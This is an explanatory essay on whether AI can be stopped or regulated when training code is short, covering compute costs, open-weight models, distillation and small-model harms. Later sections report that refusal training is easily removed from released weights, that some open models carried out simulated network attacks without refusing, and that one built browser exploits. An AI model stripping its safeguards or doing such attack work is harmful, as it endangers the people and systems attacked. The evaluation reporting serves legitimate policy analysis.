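# Whether advanced AI can be stopped or regulated once the underlying code is simple and widely available

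## The argument from simple code and what it assumes

The argument from simple code is that no government can stop or regulate artificial intelligence (AI), because the programs that produce it are short and public. A web browser has tens of millions of lines of code, but a program that trains a language model can be far shorter. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, has published one of about 200 lines. If so little code is enough, a ban on building such systems seems about as hard to enforce as a ban on a recipe.

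The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z, in what Guzman (2023) called a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Andreessen wrote that AI is the opposite of plutonium and is "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". He said that free courses and papers teach people how to build it, and that more open implementations appear every day. Stopping its spread, he argued, might take a world government that watched every computer, and then "we would not have a society left to protect".

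In its strongest form the argument has four premises.

1. The code that produces capable AI is short and public, or soon will be.
2. Whoever has the code can build a capable system.
3. Where that is not yet so, falling costs will soon make it so.
4. No government can prevent, at an acceptable cost, what people do in private with public information and ordinary hardware.

The conclusion is that no government can stop or regulate advanced AI.

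Premise 2 is false of today's leading systems. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The argument therefore needs premise 3, which turns a claim about the present into a forecast. "Capable" has to mean the same thing throughout. Falling costs bring a fixed level of ability within reach of more people, but they do not by themselves bring the frontier within reach, since a company with a hundred thousand chips benefits from the same savings. In ten years a private person might build what a laboratory built this year and still be far behind the laboratories of that time. Whether that gap is reassuring depends on whether the danger begins at some fixed level of ability or comes from having the strongest system.

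Premise 4 is partly a value judgement. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody will accept much more inspection than someone who expects better software. The premise also covers only private activity on ordinary hardware, so it doesn't apply to a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips.

### Code, weights, data and compute

In this debate, code means the text a programmer writes to train or run a model, which is separate from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes modern models as networks of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, in which each connection has a strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, similarly defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in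 response to a user's input.

Training produces the weights; nobody writes them by hand. They begin as random numbers, so the model's output is gibberish at first. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output was from the right one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this with the next example. For a large model, the training data consists of billions or trillions of examples. The code can stay the same throughout training because everything the model learns is stored in the weights.

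Training a leading model happens in stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model, using less computing but a great deal of human labour. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, which leaves its weights unchanged. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although recent "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more than earlier systems did.

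Compute means computing power, which people count either in chips or in arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips, working without pause or loss of efficiency, would need about four months.

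Code, data and weights are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this with compute, which economists would call rival, because nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one person is using it, and excludable, because whoever holds the chip can keep others off it, by unplugging it if necessary. Published data and algorithms are barely rival or excludable.

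Premise 1 depends on the methods being published, but companies can keep their methods, data and weights secret, and the leading ones withhold much of all three. Even developers who release weights often hold back the rest. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with the code for running them but not the code that trained them. So the premise is true of the general method, which anyone can read about, and much less true of the exact recipe behind any leading system. Secrecy can fail, and stolen weights would be as easy to copy as released ones, though as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft.

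Compute also constrains training far more than inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes, in a passage quoted by a critic of the paper, that individual copies of a model run on relatively little compute, which makes the computers running them extremely difficult to find. A shortage of chips can therefore stop someone from training a leading model without stopping them from using one whose weights are already circulating.

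### What John Carmack claimed

The most quoted support for premise 1 comes from John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake and later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. By 2022 he was working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any intellectual task a person can. In an interview that year on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the code for AGI would probably be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", and that one person could conceivably write it. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

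Carmack defended the estimate in February 2023, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines of code, more than one person could type in the rest of a lifetime. The core code of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only thousands of lines, although it relies on large supporting frameworks that other people wrote. His main argument was that the instructions for human intelligence cannot be very long, because a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's share at something like 40 megabytes.

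This is a decent argument for premise 1, but it doesn't support premise 2. The brain that grows from a genome has, by Carmack's figures, about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections, and it needs years of experience before it can do much that is useful. In this analogy, DNA corresponds to the code and the connections correspond to the weights. Carmack recognized this when he described present-day AI as "a simple program exploited at massive scale".

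He told Fridman that all the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive and anyone could steal it, but the thief would still have to build the right data center and then take the system through a suitable course of experience. Data centers take years to build. He expected a human-level system to need thousands of GPUs just to run, at perhaps $1,000 an hour at first. Spreading the work over a million mobile phones would not solve this, because the slow connections between them might cut the speed to a thousandth.

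Carmack did infer that a single person had more leverage at that moment than perhaps at any other in history, and he founded a company on that basis. He also held something close to premise 3. He expected costs to fall a thousandfold over a couple of decades, which would bring the $1,000 hour down to $1, and in 2023 he strongly believed that sufficient hardware would be reasonably common within ten years. He called AGI "essentially inevitable". But he did not infer that governments would be powerless, and his view was nearly the opposite of saying that it is already too late. He thought the safety debate was premature because AGI would arrive slowly enough for people to have that debate once they could see what they were debating.

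Carmack's remark has been repeated without its conditions. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), posted to an internet discussion group that September, ends the quotation a few sentences before he mentions the GPUs and the data.

It was also a prediction about a program that nobody had written. In *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, a talk that the research institute Amii posted in July 2025, Carmack was still working on unsolved fundamental problems, this time with a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick. If somebody does find the missing insights, they may keep them secret, so it is a further guess that the public will get them.

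### Four aims that "regulate" runs together

A government that wants to regulate AI may be trying to prevent some kind of system from ever existing, or only to delay it. Or it may want to set conditions on the people who build it, such as tests before release or better protection for the weights, or to punish those who use it to do harm. The argument's premises matter much more for some of these aims than for others.

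The argument is strongest against prevention. Prevention fails as soon as one group anywhere builds advanced AI, and it has to last indefinitely, so even a slow fall in costs will eventually make it fail unless controls tighten at the same pace. Anyone who accepts premises 1, 3 and 4 should expect permanent prevention to fail, even if premise 2 is not true today.

Delay requires much less. Suppose a government delays the largest training runs by five years, and a student repeats them at home in the sixth year. The government has still gained five years, and their value depends on what people did with them. Premise 2 would rule out delay only if it were true now, and Carmack's own timetable left about a decade in which the necessary hardware would be scarce.

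Regulating AI developers can be worthwhile even if hobbyists escape the rules, so long as the hobbyists' systems are much weaker. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars and fills a building with chips is easy to find. Some opponents of AI controls accept that regulating such companies is practical. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter essay hostile to most such proposals, notes that anyone who wants a lot of GPUs must strike a deal with one of two or three major suppliers, and that a limit stated in FLOP could apply to all companies alike. The essay rejects restrictions on research as legally and politically unfeasible, since they would mean arresting people for publishing papers or code online. It calls a neutral cap on compute the best compromise in theory, but argues that real legislatures, under pressure from lobbies, will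 almost certainly never pass one. That may be right, but the obstacle is political and doesn't depend on how short the code is.

Governments can punish harmful uses of AI without restricting the code, and Andreessen agrees with regulators on this point. He notes in the a16z essay that breaking into the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal used, and that if somebody thinks of a new bad use, "we ban that use". So although the essay is one of the most emphatic public statements of the argument, he does not conclude that AI is beyond the law. He objects to control over who may build and have the technology.

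Punishment comes only after the crime. A fraud trial may recover the money and deter other fraudsters, but a trial after an engineered epidemic cannot undo the damage, and some of the people who would start one do not expect to live long enough to be tried. Andreessen proposes using AI for defence in computer security and biology. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over drastic intervention.

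## How short the code is and what it leaves out

The best evidence for premise 1 is *microgpt*, a 200-line program that Karpathy put online in February 2026. It trains a small language model and then generates text with it, in plain Python, without the libraries that programmers normally use for such work. In a comment at the top of the file, Karpathy writes, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." That description is fair, but whether it supports premise 2, that anyone with the code can build a capable system, depends on how much "efficiency" covers.

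### A language model in 200 lines

The program first downloads its dataset, a list of 32,033 first names. The aim is to learn what names look like well enough to make up new ones.

A network does arithmetic, so a tokenizer first converts the text into numbered units called tokens. In microgpt, each lower-case letter is one token, and a 27th token marks where a name begins and ends. Commercial models have around 100,000 different tokens, many of which stand for whole words or pieces of words.

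The next part of the code, automatic differentiation, takes about forty lines. To train the model, the program must calculate, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. Karpathy's guide to the program, also titled *microgpt*, gives a small example. Let L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. If a grows by 0.001, L grows by 0.004, with 0.003 coming from the product ab and 0.001 from a on its own. The derivative of L with respect to a is therefore 4. microgpt records every addition and multiplication it performs, then applies the chain rule from school calculus many thousands of times. It works backwards through the record from the error to the weights, multiplying the derivatives along each path and adding the results.

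The network is a very small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It looks up 16 numbers for the current letter and 16 for its position in the name, then adds the two lists number by number. A step called attention mixes in information from earlier letters, drawing more heavily on the ones that seem relevant. A second step processes the result without looking at the other letters. The network then produces 27 scores, one for each token that could come next, and the program converts them into probabilities. The network has 4,192 weights, which Karpathy calls parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had about 1.6 billion.

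In the training loop, the program takes one name at a time and has the network predict each letter from the letters before it. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. An untrained network gives 27 tokens roughly equal probability, so its loss is −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. After each name, a standard optimizer called Adam adjusts the weights, using running averages of recent derivatives to set the size of each change. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, so the correct letter typically gets a probability of 1 in 11, up from 1 in 27. This takes about a minute on Karpathy's MacBook and uses only 3% of the program's list of names.

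To generate text, the program starts from the boundary marker, draws a letter at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that letter back in, and repeats this until it draws the marker again. The results include "kamon", "vialan" and "karia", and some existing names, such as "anna".

Karpathy writes that ChatGPT is the same loop scaled up enormously, with further training to make it conversational. He goes through the differences between microgpt and a commercial model and says none of them changes the core algorithm. So premise 1 is true of the general method, which a patient reader can learn in a weekend. But Karpathy also warns that one wrong detail in a large training run can waste millions of dollars.

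### From one minute to thirty thousand years

A simple formula estimates how much arithmetic a training run needs:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find the derivatives takes about four more. A thousand names come to about 7,000 tokens, counting the end markers, so training microgpt takes about 6 × 4,192 × 7,000, or roughly 2 × 10^8 FLOP.

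In 2026, two developers published enough detail to repeat this calculation for full-scale models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one from the chip-maker NVIDIA. Both networks consist largely of "experts", which are blocks of weights, and only a few experts are used for any given token. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion at a time, and the formula counts only those in use. The last column of the table assumes one graphics card that sustains 10^14 operations per second.

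| Training run | Parameters in use | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | about 7,000 | 2 × 10^8 | 2 millionths of a second |
| Beam, pre-training | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 1,000 years |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pre-training | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | about 2,000 years |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | varies | varies | 10^26 | about 30,000 years |

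A run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, is thus about 5 × 10^17 times as large as microgpt's. The times in the table are too favorable to the single card, because it could not hold the model. A full saved copy of Beam's training state is 7.7 terabytes, while a good gaming card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory.

The microgpt file could not perform 10^26 operations in a practical amount of time on any machine, because it handles one number at a time. At the speed it reached on Karpathy's laptop, that many operations would take about a trillion years. The comment in the file describes the improvements needed to cut this to a few months as "just efficiency".

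### What large-scale training adds

Much of the work is preparing data. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. Excluding pages in other languages, which its engineers handled separately, these documents held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 53 trillion, hand-tuned rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that scored each page for quality cut it to 9.7 trillion. To build the main classifier, the engineers had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents and then trained a small model on the labels. With a well-known public classifier instead, training would have needed about 1.35 times as much compute to predict ordinary web text equally well. The engineers also needed a detector for scanned documents, because the model that transcribed them sometimes repeated the same line over and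 over.

Data can also take most of the effort in a hobby project. In *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) built small transformers that imitate handwriting and draw sketches. He estimated that 80% of the effort went into data, 15% into speed and 5% into architecture. He released the code and weights but withheld the datasets.

Then thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 chips, which split the work and constantly exchanged results. Even when all went well, they achieved only 21% of their theoretical peak. At this scale, even a simple operation can slow training. microgpt has a four-line function that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Beam performs the same operation, but the usual chip-level program for it occupied so much of each chip that it delayed communication between chips. Replacing that program shortened each training step by 10%. *From Detection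 to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 GPUs, describes similar trouble with Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Starting a run once took more than eight hours because the processes that loaded the data were blocking one another.

Chips also break, and during the 21.9 days of Beam's pre-training the job had to recover 103 times, about five times a day. The causes of failure in Reflection's runs included power faults, dead network cards and login credentials that expired partway through. A typical restart took about an hour, mostly to get back up to speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it got there. Over the whole period, 77% of the time went into progress that the final model kept. Two engineers were always on call, and they logged every failure for the next shift.

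Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. Many of the tasks involve running software, so each attempt needed a disposable computer environment, and Reflection spread these environments over more than 20 clusters in four regions. Post-training has usually taken less compute than pre-training, but Beam's reinforcement learning used more than twice as many chip-days as its pre-training, so the table's figure for Beam leaves out a large part of the total. Beam's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in existing software, rose from 49.2% before post-training to 81.6% after it.

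None of this shows a developer which methods to use. Reflection tested every proposed change on a "ladder" of smaller models before trying it on the large one, and learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. Training a half-billion-parameter model on as many tokens per parameter as Beam takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or six months on the single card in the table. Each experiment would take that long, and most proposed changes fail or make no difference. Somebody working alone can read about methods that others have tested at scale but would struggle to find out which new ones work.

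Much of this engineering is public too. Reflection's training software grew out of NVIDIA's open-source Megatron-LM and uses several other open-source components. NVIDIA went further with Nemotron 3 Ultra and released its training recipe and training data along with the weights. Premise 1 is therefore stronger than the list of difficulties suggests, even for models not far behind the frontier, although the code runs to far more than 200 lines. But repeating the pre-training with NVIDIA's recipe and data would still take 6.6 × 10^24 operations. It might also take expertise like that of NVIDIA's engineers, because the training became unstable late in the run and switching to more precise arithmetic did not fix it.

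### Agents of a hundred lines

microgpt produces nothing that anyone needs. The argument from simple code looks stronger with agents, programs that let a language model act on a computer, because some very short ones do valuable work. The best known is mini-SWE-agent, by the team behind SWE-bench. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, its central part is about 100 lines of Python, with a bit more for the surroundings. It sends a description of the task to a language model, which replies with a command. The program runs the command, sends back whatever the computer printed, and repeats this until the model reports that it has finished.

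A program as short as mini-SWE-agent is enough for AI models to fix most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people have checked. The team's site, SWE-bench, lists a score of 65% for the program in July 2025. In 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran many newer models through the same program, and even those ranked in the low twenties and below scored around 78 to 82%. One of them cost 13 cents a task. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

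The scores rose because the model improved, while the hundred lines of code that call it hardly changed. In March 2024 the same team's earlier and much more elaborate program, SWE-agent, solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench, a larger set of 2,294 problems. The two sets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the newer program gets far better results with far simpler code.

DeepSWE, a harder test, shows this more directly. Its makers wrote the programming tasks from scratch so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that every current entry uses the same agent program, mini-SWE-agent. On the *DeepSWE* leaderboard of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 solved 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. The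 best result was therefore fourteen times the worst with the same agent program.

Model size does not explain all such differences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists scores on a later version of DeepSWE of 43.3% for Beam and 74.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model that uses only 16 billion parameters at a time when generating text. Better data, better methods or more reinforcement learning could each explain the gap, and all of these are part of training rather than the agent's hundred lines of code.

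An older and even shorter program, *chat gpt 2 in c* (Carlini, 2023), fits all the code needed to run GPT-2 into about 3,000 bytes, less than a page and a half of text. It also needs the weights that OpenAI trained, which it loads to run the model. For the smallest GPT-2, these take up about half a gigabyte, more than 100,000 times the size of the program.

Someone who copies mini-SWE-agent has a good way to use a capable model but has not built one. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can monitor the requests and cut the user off. If the model's weights are public, the user can download them without anyone's permission, but that would be just as true if the agent's code were a million lines long.

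### Three senses of "simple"

People who call AI simple may mean that the program is short, that it is easy to discover, or that it takes little computing power to run. A program can have one of these properties without the others. A program that plays perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end fits on a page, and a first-year student could think of it, but no computer will ever finish running it. If Carmack is right, the missing insights into general intelligence would fit on the backs of a few envelopes, yet well-paid people have worked for years without finding them.

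Shortness makes a program easy to copy and hard to suppress. If many people could work out a method for themselves, keeping it unpublished gains little time. But of these three properties, only low cost puts a capable system within an individual's reach, as premise 2 requires. microgpt is short, but it was not easy to discover. The transformer dates from 2017, after decades of research on neural networks, and Karpathy describes his file as the product of a "decade-long obsession" with simplifying language models. The program is cheap to run only because it has 4,192 parameters and learns from a list of names.

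The reason the code is short also counts against the argument. A web browser's code is long because somebody has to write down each thing the browser does, whereas a language model picks up grammar, chemistry and programming from data, using many chips. Researchers once tried to build such knowledge in by hand, and their programs were longer and worked less well. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use large amounts of computing tend to beat methods that rely on what researchers already know. If he is right, the code for a capable model will be short whether training costs ten dollars or ten billion, so its length is no evidence that an individual can match a large developer.

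Prices are better evidence. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that Karpathy's nanochat, a fuller program of about 8,000 lines, trains a model that can just about hold a conversation for around $100, and that a twelve-hour run slightly outperforms GPT-2. That price assumes renting eight chips for a total of $24 an hour, or $3 each. Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning together took about 10 million chip-hours. Even at $3 an hour, which is cheap for the newer chips that Reflection used, that would cost about $30 million, not counting salaries, data preparation or failed experiments. A hobbyist cannot pay that, but a well-funded start-up, a very rich individual or almost any government could.

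## Capability copied from existing models

Reflection published Beam's weights, so others can have Beam without spending $30 million to train it. This supports a stronger form of premise 2, that an individual doesn't need to train a capable system because a company has already trained one and put it online. The individual doesn't need the hardware for training either. A few GPUs can be enough to run even a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

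### Three ways to copy a model

The easiest way to copy capability from an existing model is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. After that, the only cost is running the model.

The leading models are still too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked first among open-weight models in early December 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it shares its base with a predecessor of 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, as is common, that many parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a large gaming card. Three rented machines with eight 80-gigabyte chips each could hold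 them. At $3 an hour per chip, the rate behind nanochat's $100 figure, the machines would cost $72 an hour, which many people could afford for an afternoon.

Most users would not rent the chips themselves, since companies run open-weight models and charge by the token. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared advertised prices. A simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, closed models from Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

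The second way is fine-tuning, which means training a downloaded model a little further on one's own examples. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 30 billion × 10 million, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, for fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on ten million tokens, about a hundred books. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second can do that in five hours. A common shortcut trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which saves enough memory to fine-tune the model on a good gaming card.

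Five hours of fine-tuning can teach a model a specialty or a style, but it won't turn a mediocre model into a leading one. K3.1 Pro is also a fine-tuned model in a sense, because Moonshot made it by training its earlier Kimi K3 further. But according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, that training used reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and substantially more post-training compute than K3 had received. Beam needed thousands of chips for that stage alone.

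The third way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned to solve the problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs about $8 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens of answers would cost about $8,000, although the strongest models cost more. The same card would take about three weeks to train a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens.

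But a model that started from random weights would learn very little from a billion tokens, since Beam needed 23.8 trillion. Distillers therefore usually start with a pre-trained model, which an individual would have to download. Without open weights, individuals would have little to fine-tune and no model worth using as the starting point for distillation.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

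How much this helps premise 2 depends on how good the downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale.

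| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

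Epoch AI averaged the lag between open-weight models and the best models of any kind over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. This avoids measuring only on the day an open model is released, when the lag looks shortest. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the difference on the same index was five points on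 September 1, 2026.

The true gap is probably larger, partly because developers can tune their models to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 benchmarks, reports that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Closed developers also hold some models back. Raschka and Epoch AI both compare open models only with closed ones that the public can use or test, so neither of their figures measures the gap to the best system inside a laboratory.

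Hacking is among the more dangerous capabilities a model can have, so it should be measured separately. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

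All these figures are for models that need several data-centre chips. The lag is longer for someone who has only a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 analysis that found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance "within a year or less". That estimate is more than a year old and may no longer be exact.

So an individual who rents hardware can run models roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling three to ten months ago, or perhaps a year ago if they use only a private machine. These models are far more capable than any that one person could train alone. This supports premise 2 for any danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, though the delay gives defenders months to prepare. It doesn't support the claim that an individual can run a model that matches the most advanced ones.

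### What Moonshot could and could not settle

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a careful developer can do about copying. Moonshot offered the model through its own apps from October 23, 2026. It published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on November 4, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For twelve days, the company had users and could still have decided not to publish the weights.

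Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material left in and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

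The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the rest presumably came with general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Moonshot's cuts made little difference to what the public could already get. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts left K3.1 Pro slightly below the existing record for open models, which it would otherwise have broken.

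In July 2026, British and American government testers found the original Kimi K3 well behind the top US models in cyberattack ability, with an overall score of 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3.1 Pro did much better on a different test in December, performing about as well on simulated corporate networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on one small network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Each success cost about $42, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

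Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and these networks had no human defenders, so we can't tell from this test whether either model could break into a well-protected company. Neither completed the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models have. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests, and in June the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from the model. But by November anyone in the world could download a model about as good at these attacks.

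Before release, a developer can decide what the model learns from, how large it is, who tests it, and whether to release the weights at all. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo such training easily. Releasing the weights also permanently gives up the control over access that a developer needs to monitor use, block requests and ban users. Some developers do less than Moonshot did. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the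 Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

A developer cannot recall model weights the way a car maker recalls faulty cars, because it does not know who has them. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer and can be copied again without anyone keeping count. Releasing a corrected version does not remove the faulty one from other people's disks, and those who want the fault will keep it. A court could order everyone to delete a model, but it could not check that they had. Barnett points out that verifying deletion is an unsolved problem even for unreleased models, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop further copying, though they would struggle to confirm that it had stopped.

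### The dispute over distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

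Distillation is common in the industry and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

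A company that copied its rivals and one that independently repeated their work would both arrive a few months late, so the lag doesn't show which happened. Some evidence favours independent work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, ahead of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just short of Claude Opus 5.5. A model that only imitated GPT-6 Astra would be unlikely to beat it by that much, though K3.1 Pro might have learned from several models at once. Moonshot also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which it would hardly need if copied answers were enough.

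If the US official is right, the best open-weight models depend on continued access to closed American ones, and American companies could widen the lag by detecting and blocking bulk collection of their models' answers. If the others are right, blocking it would help less. Either way, copying on this scale is not something an individual does at home. A hobbyist can distil a narrow skill for a few thousand dollars, but the accusation concerns companies that already have large models, thousands of chips and staff who know how to use them.

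### Harms that need only a small model

Some harmful uses don't need a leading model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that policy has concentrated on large models and neglected the risks from small ones. Puri downloaded the test results of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% is a middling level of ability, and Puri concedes that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

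The second part of the paper estimates how much computing a harmful campaign would take. Puri broke documented cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the texts, images and audio clips that a model would have to generate. Puri then measured the computing needed to produce such items on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Because nobody knows the exact length of each message or recording, Puri ran the simulation many times with different values. In most runs, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip was enough. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing than even the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

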